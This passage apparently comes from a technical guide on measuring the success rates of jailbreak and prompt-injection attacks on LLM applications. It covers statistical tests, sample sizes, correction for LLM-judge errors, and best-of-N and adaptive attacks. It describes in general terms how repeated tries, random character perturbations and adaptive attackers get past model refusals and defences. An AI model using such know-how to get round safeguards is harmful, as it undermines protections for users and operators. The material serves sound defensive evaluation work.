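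| Comparison | Fisher's p-value | Probability that the second model has the higher true rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini (0) and hermes3:3b (7) | 0.013 | 99.7% |
| llama3.1:8b (1) and hermes3:3b (7) | 0.061 | 98.4% |
| gpt-4o-mini (0) and llama3.1:8b (1) | 1.00 | 75% |

The developer may conclude from the result of 0 against 7 that attacks like these succeed more often against the assistant with hermes3:3b than against the assistant with gpt-4o-mini and its filter. The size of the difference remains uncertain. The conclusion still holds without the odd answer about a GPS navigator that the judge counted as a success, since the comparison is then 0 against 6, with a p-value of 0.027.

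The result of 1 against 7 is suggestive, and a developer with no other reason to prefer hermes3:3b can reasonably drop it. If hermes3:3b were much cheaper or better at the shop's real work, running more attacks before deciding would make sense. The two columns seem to disagree, since 0.061 is above the conventional 0.05 cutoff and 98.4% sounds close to certain. Fisher's test, which produces the 0.061, is cautious with small numbers. Bowyer and colleagues cite an old proof that it matches a Bayesian analysis with extremely pessimistic priors, which assume in effect that one model is perfect and the other hopeless.

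Counts of 0 and 1 successful attacks don't show which system is safer. One more success with gpt-4o-mini would have made the counts equal and lowered the 75% to 50%. The test also doesn't show that the two systems are equally safe, because true success rates of 0.1% and 3% would produce exactly these counts about 30% of the time.

### How many attacks would be enough

If the aim is to show that a rate lies below some limit, and no attack succeeds, the number of attempts needed is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − limit), rounded up:

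| True rate to rule out | Attempts needed, all unsuccessful |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.5% or more | 598 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

Lowering the upper limit on the attack success rate tenfold requires about ten times as many attempts. A team with a few hundred results therefore can't show that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds.

These numbers are minimums, and a good model can easily fail tests of this size by bad luck. A model with a true attack success rate of 0.1% gets through 299 attempts without a successful attack only 74% of the time. A developer who wants to allow one successful attack and still claim a rate below 1% needs 473 attempts, and the same model then passes 92% of the time.

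Telling two models apart takes more. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 when the difference is real. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of attempts per model is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 5% and 10%, this comes to about 430 attempts per model, or about 470 with Fisher's test, which is conservative. Distinguishing 5% from 20% takes only about 75 attempts per model, but distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates either the number of attempts needed for a given power or the power that a fixed number of attempts provides. By the formula above, 56 attempts per model give about a 17% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%. For the same number of attempts to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference from a model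 with a 5% rate, the other model's true rate would have to be around 23%.

Fox's test could therefore detect a model that was several times as vulnerable as another, and it apparently did, but it would usually have missed a doubling of the rate. Before running a test, it is worth working out how large a difference it can detect, because a developer who does this afterwards may be tempted to read "no significant difference" as "no difference".

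Even large tests leave noticeable uncertainty. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates with Wilson confidence intervals for eight attacking models against two Meta models. The most effective attacker succeeded against the smaller model 10.27% of the time, with an interval from 8.83% to 11.91%. That interval spans about three percentage points, and its width implies about 1,500 attempts.

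### Rewordings of one question are not independent

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that each attempt is independent of the others. But Fox tried several wordings of each question, and a second success on the same question adds less information than a success on a new one.

Statisticians call a group of related attempts a cluster. Suppose that each question appears in m wordings, and that the results for two wordings of the same question have a correlation of r. Clustering then multiplies the variance of the average success rate by the design effect:

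design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information. If r = 0, results for different wordings of one question are no more alike than results for different questions, so every attempt counts as independent. If r = 1, all wordings of a question succeed or fail together, so each question counts as only one independent attempt.

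With four wordings per question, close to the average in Fox's test, and an invented correlation of 0.5 between their results, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The 56 attempts then give about as much information as 22 independent ones. The upper bound for zero successes rises from 5.2% to about 13%, and the Wilson interval for hermes3:3b widens from 6–24% to about 4–32%. Ruling out a true rate of 1% would take about 750 attempts instead of 299.

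A correlation r of 0.5 is within the range seen in tests of ability, but those tests measure correct answers, so they don't show that 0.5 is realistic for successful attacks. Miller gives standard errors with and without clustering for three such tests, measured on Anthropic's models. They were 3.05 times as large with clustering for DROP, which asks many questions about each text, 1.88 times for MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects, and the cluster sizes then imply correlations of very roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A developer can estimate r from a log with a fair number of successes. If the log has none, it contains no information about r, and the cautious choice is to count questions instead of attempts.

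Counting questions weakens Fox's clearest result. There were probably 16 of them, and hermes3:3b gave way at least once on between four and six. Fisher's test for 0 of 16 against 6 of 16 gives a p-value of 0.02, but for 0 of 16 against 4 of 16 it is 0.10. Whether the difference between gpt-4o-mini and hermes3:3b counts as significant thus depends on how the five self-harm successes were spread over the questions, which only the full log would reveal. For gpt-4o-mini alone, 0 of 16 questions leaves an upper bound of 17%. (This is a bound on the share of questions that succeed in at least one wording, so it isn't directly comparable with the 5.2%.)

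Researchers often ignore clustering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites Messing's 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Kaplan puts most questions in six wordings and treats the question, not the wording, as the independent unit, so he calculates intervals by resampling whole questions with all their wordings. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, however, the standard correction for clustering still produced intervals that missed the true value too often when tests were small. The only method that reached the right coverage at every test size was a Bayesian model that gives each group of questions its own success rate and estimates how widely those rates vary.

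A developer can also use the design effect to decide how to spend a fixed budget. With 14 questions and a correlation of 0.5, no number of rewordings can provide more information than 28 independent attempts would. Sending the same wording several times has a similar limit. Miller splits the variance into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to the randomness of the replies, and repetition reduces only the second part. In his worked example, two replies per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. New questions reduce both parts, so a developer who is estimating a success rate will want more questions. Rewordings are still useful for discovering that a question can succeed at all, so a developer who is looking for weaknesses will want many of them.

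Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the system being tested and can even increase the variance. An attack that succeeded on 60% of tries may then succeed every time, and one that succeeded on 40% may never succeed.

### Running identical attacks on both models

Fisher's test treats the two sets of attacks as unrelated. If both models received exactly the same attacks, the developer can compare them attack by attack, and differences in how hard the attacks are will largely cancel out. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra attempts. The gain is larger when the same attacks tend to succeed against both models. By his formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores halves the variance of the difference, if both sets of scores have the same variance.

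When each attack either succeeds or fails, the standard way to compare two models is McNemar's test. It uses only the attacks that succeeded against one model but not the other, because the rest cannot show which model is safer. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of these attacks would be equally likely to have succeeded against either one, like a coin toss. The test calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

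Suppose that Fox ran identical attacks on llama3.1:8b and hermes3:3b. The totals of 1 and 7 are compatible with two different logs:

| What the log shows | Attacks that beat only llama3.1:8b | Attacks that beat only hermes3:3b | McNemar's exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one attack that beat llama3.1:8b also beat hermes3:3b | 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| It did not | 1 | 7 | 0.070 |

Both logs have the same attack success rates, but only the first would count as evidence of a difference by the usual convention. A paired comparison therefore needs the verdict on every attempt. Saving the attacks and replaying them helps, because a tool that has a language model write new rewordings for every scan produces sets of attacks that do not match.

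Arawjo recommends the mid-p variant of the test for small samples because the exact version is too conservative. In his simulations, the mid-p test detected a real difference 33% of the time, compared with 28% for the exact test, without producing too many false alarms on average. For the two logs above, it would give p-values of 0.016 and 0.039. These still assume that rewordings are independent, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

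To estimate the size of the difference, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two systems. Arawjo reports that this method gets worse beyond about 125 items and prefers an older formula by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying the normal approximation. The formula's coverage stayed above 90% in every setting he tried, while the Bayesian method's fell to 89% in one. The Bayesian method was somewhat better at detecting real differences (24% against 20%). The Bonett–Price interval for the gap between gpt-4o-mini and hermes3:3b runs from 2 to 22 percentage points.

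Some attacks will succeed against one model and not the other purely by chance, because a model's replies vary between runs. Kaplan measures this variation by drawing two samples from the same model and comparing them as if they came from different models. The difference should be near zero. A developer can do the same with one extra run. A gap between two models deserves little weight if it is no larger than the gap between two runs of one model.

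### Picking the best of several models

Suppose that a developer tests five models with 56 attacks each and chooses the one with the lowest rate. If all five have a true rate of 5%, each has a 5.7% chance of a clean result. The probability that at least one of them gets it is

1 − (1 − 0.057)^5 ≈ 25%

So one time in four, the developer will find a model that scores 0% and looks better than the others but is no better. This calculation assumes that the models' results are independent. If the models all face the same attacks, their results will tend to be correlated, which makes the chance somewhat lower. The chance rises quickly with the number of candidates. Arawjo gives the example of a team choosing among 40 combinations of 8 models and 5 sets of instructions. If every combination had a true rate of 5%, the chance that at least one would score 0% would be about 90%.

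The model that does best in such a comparison usually looks safer than it is, because the developer chose it partly for its luck. The upper bound for each model therefore has to be higher. To be 95% sure that the bounds for all five models hold at once, the developer can use the Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for small tests. It reduces the error allowed for each model from 5% to 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1%, which raises the upper bound for 0 of 56 from 5.2% to 7.9%.

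Comparing several pairs of models creates the same problem, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Fox's three models make three pairs, so Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one. This gives 0.038 for 0 against 7, still under 0.05, and 0.12 for 1 against 7. *evalci* applies the method to every pair so that nobody can report only the flattering ones. When a model has fewer than five successes, Arawjo prefers a refinement by Shaffer. If two of three models differ, the third cannot be equal to both, so the refinement leaves the p-value for 1 against 7 at 0.061.

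Fox singled out self-harm because it had the highest rate of the four categories, but the worst of four small groups will often look alarming by chance. Her observation is a good reason to write and run more self-harm attacks.

A developer who picks the model that did best on one set of attacks can run a new set on that model alone and estimate its attack success rate only from the new results. A model with a true rate of 5% that resisted all of the first 56 attacks by luck has just a 5.7% chance of resisting another 56.

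## How grading errors change the result

The intervals for Fox's three models don't account for grading errors. Her judge was a language model, which can count failed attacks as successes and miss attacks that succeeded. Running more attempts narrows the interval but doesn't correct these mistakes, so a large test can produce a narrow interval that doesn't contain the true success rate.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

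Two numbers describe how often a judge is right or wrong:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags as successful.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge flags anyway.

"Successful" here means that a careful person applying the application's own rules would call the response a violation. The judge flags a fraction TPR of the attempts that succeeded and a fraction FPR of those that failed, so on average

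observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models.

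Fox doesn't report her judge's error rates. Suppose the TPR was 85% and the FPR 10%. Correcting the 12.5% success rate she observed for hermes3:3b would then give (0.125 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10), or about 3.3%. In a test of 56 attempts, about two would be real successes and 54 would be failures. The judge would flag 1.6 of the successes and 5.4 of the failures on average, so most of the seven flagged attempts would be false alarms.

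### Why false alarms dominate

Most attacks on a good model fail, and the judge can wrongly mark any failed attack as successful. With the error rates above, a system that resists every attack still gets an observed success rate of 10%. Two systems with true rates of 1% and 3% get observed rates of 10.8% and 12.3%, so most of the threefold difference between them disappears. This judge's errors cancel out only when the true rate is 40%. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

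The correction depends heavily on the FPR, which a developer has to estimate by comparing the judge's verdicts with a person's. Suppose that a person has labelled 20 failed attacks. One verdict more or less then changes the answer completely:

| Failed attacks the judge flagged | Estimated FPR | 12.5% corrects to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 9.4% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | −3.6% |

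A negative rate is impossible, so the developer would report zero. The correction also magnifies any error in the numerator, because it divides by TPR − FPR, a difference known as Youden's J. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and 3.3 points when J is 0.3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J before trusting a corrected figure.

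### One judge, different errors on different systems

If the judge in Fox's test had wrongly flagged 10% of failed attacks on every system, the chance of no flags in 56 attempts on gpt-4o-mini would have been only 0.3%. Its false positive rate on that system was almost certainly much lower than 10%. Azure's filter answered many of the attacks with a fixed notice, which is easy to grade. The replies from hermes3:3b were hard to grade because they mixed dangerous requests with outdoor products.

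Chouldechova and colleagues show how far such differences can distort a comparison. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge grades 80% of responses correctly on each, but the observed success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. From these figures, the judge's TPR and FPR work out to 90% and 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. The observed rates differ despite equal accuracy because the judge makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second.

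Real judges also make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a harmless kind of response typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake on other models. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own output when grading. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system.

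Error rates estimated by labeling one model's responses may not apply to the next model. Fiedler tested this on academic questions, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models reversed the biology result, with a confidence interval that excluded the correct direction. Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each model, along with a confidence interval for the difference. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing error rates, and with 20 labels per model it would nearly always include zero.

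### Five judges and 6,840 responses

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five judges from different companies grade the same responses. Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), had run automated attacks on three Anthropic models. A scoring model flagged 6,840 attempts as apparent successes, and the five judges reviewed them:

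| Judge | Share of the 6,840 called harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 66.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.0% |

The strictest judge would have counted about 1,370 successful attacks and the most lenient about 4,550. The four judges other than Gemini agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts, but with Gemini on only 53% to 59%. This disagreement doesn't prove Gemini wrong, since nobody checked a large sample by hand.

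Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four of the five judges called the response harmful, and 3,217 of the 6,840 met that threshold. In the attacks that all three models faced, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.39% if one vote was enough and 1.37% if all five judges had to agree. The number of votes required also changed which of two models looked weaker. Franco argues that using the same panel throughout preserves the gaps between models, but the example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows that the gaps can still change.

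The original scoring model was even less reliable. In one series of attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the attempts that the scoring model had flagged as successful. By the panel's count, 7.7% of all attempts in that series succeeded, so the scoring model must have flagged about 49%. The panel reviewed only flagged attempts, so it could remove false alarms but could not find missed successes.

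Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes over repeated verdicts from a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B. Going from one verdict to five raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. The task was to choose the better of two responses, so these figures don't carry over to safety tests, but judges of harmful content may also make the same mistakes as one another.

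### Adding the judge's uncertainty to the interval

A Wilson interval around the observed rate covers only the uncertainty from the number of attempts. Lee and colleagues add the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Let n be the number of attempts, m₀ the number of failed attacks with human labels, and m₁ the number of successful ones. If p is the observed rate and t the corrected rate, the approximate variance of t is

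[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

Their interval uses this variance, with small adjustments that improve it for small samples. When t is near zero, the last term almost vanishes, so labels on failed attacks matter most. The table applies their method to an observed rate of 12.5%, with a TPR of 85% estimated from 20 successes and an FPR of 10%. It treats attempts as independent.

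| Attempts | Failed attacks with human labels | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 20 | 0% to 22% |
| 56 | 200 | 0% to 20% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0% to 16% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0% to 9% |

A narrow interval needs both more attempts and more labels. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a labelling budget between successes and failures. For this judge and a budget of 200 labels, the rule assigns about 170 labels to failed attacks and 30 to successful ones. Finding 30 successes may be difficult, because at a true rate of 3.3% a random sample of 200 attempts contains about seven successes.

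In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labels, intervals that accounted for the judge's errors contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored those errors almost never did, except at a few true rates. The method still relies on the human labels being correct and on the judge having the same error rates on the labelled responses as on the test.

A developer with human labelers could also skip the judge and have them grade a random sample of the test. Lee and colleagues work out when this gives a more precise estimate than correcting the judge's results. At a true rate of 3.3%, with the error rates above, the corrected estimate has about five times the variance of a human-only estimate from the same number of labels, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of attempts. The corrected estimate would be more precise only if the judge's FPR were below about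 2%. They tested seven judges on a set of human preferences between chatbots, and none was accurate enough to give a more precise estimate than human-only grading, although one judge did so on an easier benchmark.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different question, whether a failure rate is below a fixed limit. Its test converts the limit into the rate the judge would report for a system at that limit. For a limit of 5% and the same judge, that is 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 13.75%. It then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the attempts and the judge's error rates. With 1,000 attempts and labels on 200 failures and 20 successes, the system passes if the judge flags fewer than 9.9% of attempts.

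But this judge flags about 10% of attempts even when every attack fails, so a perfectly safe system would fail the test about half the time. If the judge's false positive rate were 1%, the pass mark would be about 3.5%, and such a system would pass easily. Or a person could read 220 randomly chosen attempts, and the system would pass if at most five of the attacks had succeeded.

Feng and colleagues' theorem on protection against passing an unsafe system allows an additional error that shrinks only as the numbers of attempts and labels grow, although they describe the protection as a guarantee for finite samples. They also warn that their approximations may be poor when failures are rare or there are fewer than five labels, and both are likely in tests of a well-defended application. The developer also needs separate labels for choosing the judge, because picking the one that does best on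 the labels used to measure its accuracy makes it look more accurate than it is.

### Reading the verdicts by hand

For a test of a few dozen or a few hundred attempts, a person can do most of the correction directly:

1. Write down what counts as a violation before reading any responses, with examples on both sides of the line.
2. Mix flagged and unflagged responses, and hide the judge's verdicts and the models' names from the reader.
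3. Read every flagged response and a random sample of the unflagged ones, in full.
4. Have a second person read the unclear cases and some of the others, and record where the two disagree.

Suppose a judge flagged 125 of 1,000 attempts and the reader confirms 28 of those as violations. The reader also checks 100 of the 875 unflagged responses. If one of those is a violation, the best estimate is that the judge missed about nine successes among the 875, which gives a total rate of 3.7%. If none is, the judge could have missed as many as 26, so the rate lies between 2.8% and about 5.4%. This range covers only these 1,000 attempts, and a prediction about future attacks is less certain. The reader checks 225 responses in total, all from the system itself, so the estimate doesn't rely on error rates borrowed from another model. With only 56 attempts, the reader can check every response instead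 of sampling.

The written definition matters most in cases like the disputed success in Fox's test, where the assistant answered a question about making a gun with a GPS navigator. A shop that bans instructions for making weapons would reject the judge's verdict, leaving 6 successes in 56 attempts, unless it also bans linking its products with weapons, which would keep the count at 7. Rejecting the verdict moves the Wilson interval only from 6–24% to 5–21%, so the verdict matters less than the size of the test, but it could still decide whether the system meets a fixed limit of six successes. The shop would also need the log to correct the category counts, because Fox's table lists only one success under violence, and that one seems to be the duffel bag.

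The GPS answer appears helpful at first but gives nothing useful. Franco found the reverse in about a fifth of a small sample of responses that all five judges had called harmful. These responses opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content. A reader who looks only at the first lines would misjudge both kinds.

### Changing the judge

The judge is often a hosted model, so its provider can update or retire it. Suppose a new judge has the same TPR of 85% but an FPR of 2% instead of 10%. At a true rate of 3.3%, the observed rate falls from 12.5% to 4.8% even though the application has not changed. A developer who replaced the judge and the application's model in the same week might attribute the whole drop to the new model.

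A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax models as judges on four sets of human-labelled examples and found no reliable improvement from one release to the next. Before switching, the developer can run the new judge on responses that people have already labelled and count its mistakes.

To keep results comparable after switching judges, the developer should have the new judge grade all the stored responses from the earlier test as well as the new ones. If it re-grades only the responses that the old judge flagged, the results will still leave out successful attacks that the old judge missed. If the old judge is still available, it can grade the new responses too, and a person can start by reviewing the attempts on which the two judges disagree. Re-grading removes the effect of switching judges, but the new judge may still make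 different errors on each version of the application.

All of this requires the developer to have kept the full responses. The log should also contain the judge's version, instructions, settings and raw output. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software recorded a default verdict whenever it could not read a judge's answer. Because they had not saved the raw output, they could not tell how many verdicts were real. In a red-team test, a default of "attack failed" would make the application look safer every time the judge's answer was unreadable.

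## What repeated and adaptive attacks add

Most of the attack success rates so far come from one or a few attempts at each goal. A user who gets a refusal can ask again, and a one-try rate doesn't show how often such a user will eventually succeed.

Two hypothetical systems both have a one-try rate of 1%. On system A, every goal has a 1% chance of success at each try. On system B, one goal in 100 succeeds every time and the others never do. After 100 tries at each goal, an attacker will have achieved about 63% of the goals on system A, by the any-of-K formula, but only 1% on system B.

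Trying each goal ten times reveals a difference between these systems that a single try per goal can't. With 100 goals, that makes 1,000 attempts per system, about ten of which succeed. On system A, those successes are spread across nine or ten goals, while on system B they are all on the same goal.

The repetition experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues included many harmless prompts, but Nguyen and colleagues found that repetition also had a large effect on Llama 2 7B with 50 harmful requests. Their judge counted no successes when the model answered each request once, but when it answered each one 100 times, the judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. An informal manual check put that share at about 42%. Grading errors add up over many tries. If a judge wrongly marks a random 1% of failed attempts as successes, about 63% of goals will seem to have succeeded after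 100 tries, even if every attempt failed.

### Goals of unequal difficulty

Real systems usually lie somewhere between A and B. The beta-binomial model describes them by giving each goal its own probability of success, which stays the same at every try. These probabilities vary from goal to goal according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The one-try rate is the average probability, α ÷ (α + β), and

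any-of-K rate = 1 − [β ÷ (α + β)] × [(β + 1) ÷ (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + K − 1) ÷ (α + β + K − 1)]

| System | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all goals equally hard | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Beta-binomial, α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| B: one goal in 100 always succeeds | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The model approaches system A if α and β both grow in a fixed ratio, and system B if both shrink towards zero. For large K, the share of goals the attack has still not achieved falls roughly in proportion to K^(−α), so α determines how much an attacker gains by persisting.

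### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

If a test includes at least K tries per goal, the developer can estimate the any-of-K rate without such a model. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses an unbiased formula for a goal with c successes in n tries. It calculates the share of possible groups of K tries, drawn from those n, that contain at least one success. With 2 successes in 20 tries, the formula gives an any-of-5 rate of 45%. Putting the observed 10% success rate into the ordinary any-of-K formula gives 41%, which is too low.

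To predict more tries than the test included, a developer needs a model of how difficulty varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER:

1. Attack every goal n times and count the successes for each.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most probable under the beta-binomial model.
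3. Start from the any-of-n rate that the test measured and extend it to N tries:

any-of-N rate = 1 − (1 − any-of-n rate) × (n ÷ N)^α

Suppose the any-of-100 rate is 75% and α is 0.37. Making ten times as many tries multiplies the share of goals on which every try fails by 0.1^0.37, or about 0.43. That share falls from 25% to 11%, so the predicted any-of-1,000 rate is 89%. In one of their tests with roughly these numbers, the true rate was 92.6%.

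They tested 159 harmful requests with three automated attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges, which makes 12 combinations. To find the true rates, they made 10,000 attempts per request in each combination. SABER's predictions for 1,000 tries, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results average 1.66.)

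The simpler method of putting each goal's observed success rate into the any-of-K formula was off by 12.04 points. It treats any goal with no successes in the test as impossible. But a goal with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

A small test can still be useful. With about 800 attempts in total, the average error was 3.0 points for ten tries at each of 80 goals, about 3.4 points for five tries at each of 159 goals, and 3.5 points for 20 tries at each of 40 goals.

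The ranking of attacks again depended on the number of tries. With one try against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request succeeded less often than attacks written by a specially trained model. By 15 tries, the random changes succeeded more often, and by 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for the trained model's attacks.

### When the prediction fails

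SABER assumes that tries at the same goal are independent and that the attack method, the system and the judge don't change. It also assumes that difficulty follows a Beta distribution, which fitted the data acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. The predictions were too low in nine of the 12, by as much as six points (82.5% instead of 88.6%), making the models look safer than they were.

A Beta distribution also gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. That is wrong for system B, or for an application whose filter blocks some requests every time. Feng, Liu and colleagues suggest adding a share of goals that never succeed, which makes the curve level off. But a limited test can't distinguish a goal that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a million tries.

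Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove a more general limit. With n tries per goal, the results determine the any-of-K rate only up to K = n. For larger K, different distributions of difficulty usually fit the same results but predict different rates, and testing more goals doesn't resolve this. In their example of 128 mathematics problems, the results from 16 tries per problem were compatible with Llama 3 8B solving anywhere from 83% to 99.9% of the problems within 1,000 tries, even with sampling noise removed. With 64 tries per problem, the range narrowed to 93.2–93.4%.

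If a share q of goals withstands n tries each, the share that withstands a larger number K lies between q^(K/n) and q. For example, if 90 of 100 goals withstand ten tries each, between 35% and 90% would withstand 100. The any-of-100 rate, the share of goals on which at least one of 100 tries succeeds, would therefore be between 10% and 65%. It would be 65% if all goals were equally hard, as on system A, and 10% if tries on each goal either always or never succeeded, as on system B. Allowing for the sample of only 100 goals widens the range for this rate to between 5% and 86%.

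A developer worried about 50 tries should therefore make 50 tries at some of the goals if the budget allows. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, recommend giving each new try to the goal with the fewest successes so far. Over hundreds of tries, it makes almost no difference whether a goal's success rate per try is 25% or 75%, but the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters a lot. This method greatly improved predictions in simulations with a few very hard goals, but they could not separate its benefit from that of the beta-binomial model on their real data.

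### One success or a repeatable one

The any-of-K rate counts a goal as achieved whether the attack worked once in 100 tries or every time. One success is enough to cause public embarrassment, because the user only needs a screenshot. One is also enough if the assistant can issue an irreversible refund, or if someone wants a single dangerous answer and can recognise a correct one.

Someone who wants to misuse a system dependably, for example by having a shop's assistant write thousands of scam messages, needs an attack that keeps working. At a 1% success rate, each message takes about 100 tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the probability that ten tries in a row all succeed is p^10, which is practically zero for every goal on system A and 100% for the one weak goal on system B. System B is therefore worse for dependable misuse, although system A is worse for embarrassment.

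Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if all k repeated evaluations rate it harmful. They tested four automated attacks on five open-weight models. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten instead of a single one lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, including a drop from 96% to 80% for one attack.

The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero. The judge had been giving inconsistent verdicts, so the drop doesn't show that the attacks were unreliable or how often the same attack would work again. The size of the test is also unclear, since the paper mentions both a set of ten prompts and one of 1,000.

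A developer can measure repeatability more directly by sending each successful input another 20 times and having a person grade the new responses. If the main worry is misuse that works reliably, an input that succeeds 18 times needs a fix before one that succeeds once. Most inputs probably give consistent results. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), single responses from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the combined result of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

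A hosted model can give different responses to the same prompt even with the temperature set to zero. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at that setting. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Attackers who adapt

A persistent attacker will rarely send the same message 100 times. After each refusal, a person or a program can read the reply and change the next input. The attempts are then no longer independent, and the chance of success may rise as the attacker learns. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their method, and SABER's assumptions exclude them too.

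Apart from sampling and grading errors, a fixed list of prompts gives only a lower bound on what the best adaptive attacker can achieve, because that attacker could send everything on the list and then try something new. The difference can be large. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human and automated attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. The paper criticises the common practice of testing defences with prompts that worked against earlier models.

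*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against several defences that had done well against the fixed attacks. The researchers had selected 40 cases in which the model was vulnerable, so the 50% figure isn't an estimate of how often attacks would succeed in general.

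A low attack success rate may also mean that the list of attacks is weak. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so almost any filter would have seemed to work on that model.

A single adaptive tool still falls short of the best possible attacker. *AutoDojo*'s adaptive attacker sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, especially against weak defences. A developer should therefore run both kinds of attack and count a goal as achieved if either succeeds.

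### Limiting the number of tries

An application developer can't retrain a hosted model at will, but can often control how many tries an attacker gets, so that number of tries is the value of K worth modelling.

A limit on retries restricts an attacker only within the period it covers. An account that can send 20 messages an hour allows 3,360 tries in a week. A developer who tests 20 tries per goal has therefore measured the risk from one hour of attacks. A cap on total refused requests would set a firmer limit, at least for each account.

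Suspending accounts can reduce the number much further. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that a monitor flags each failed try with probability d. If the developer suspends the account at the r-th flag, the probability that the attacker succeeds first is

1 − [d(1 − p) ÷ (p + d(1 − p))]^r

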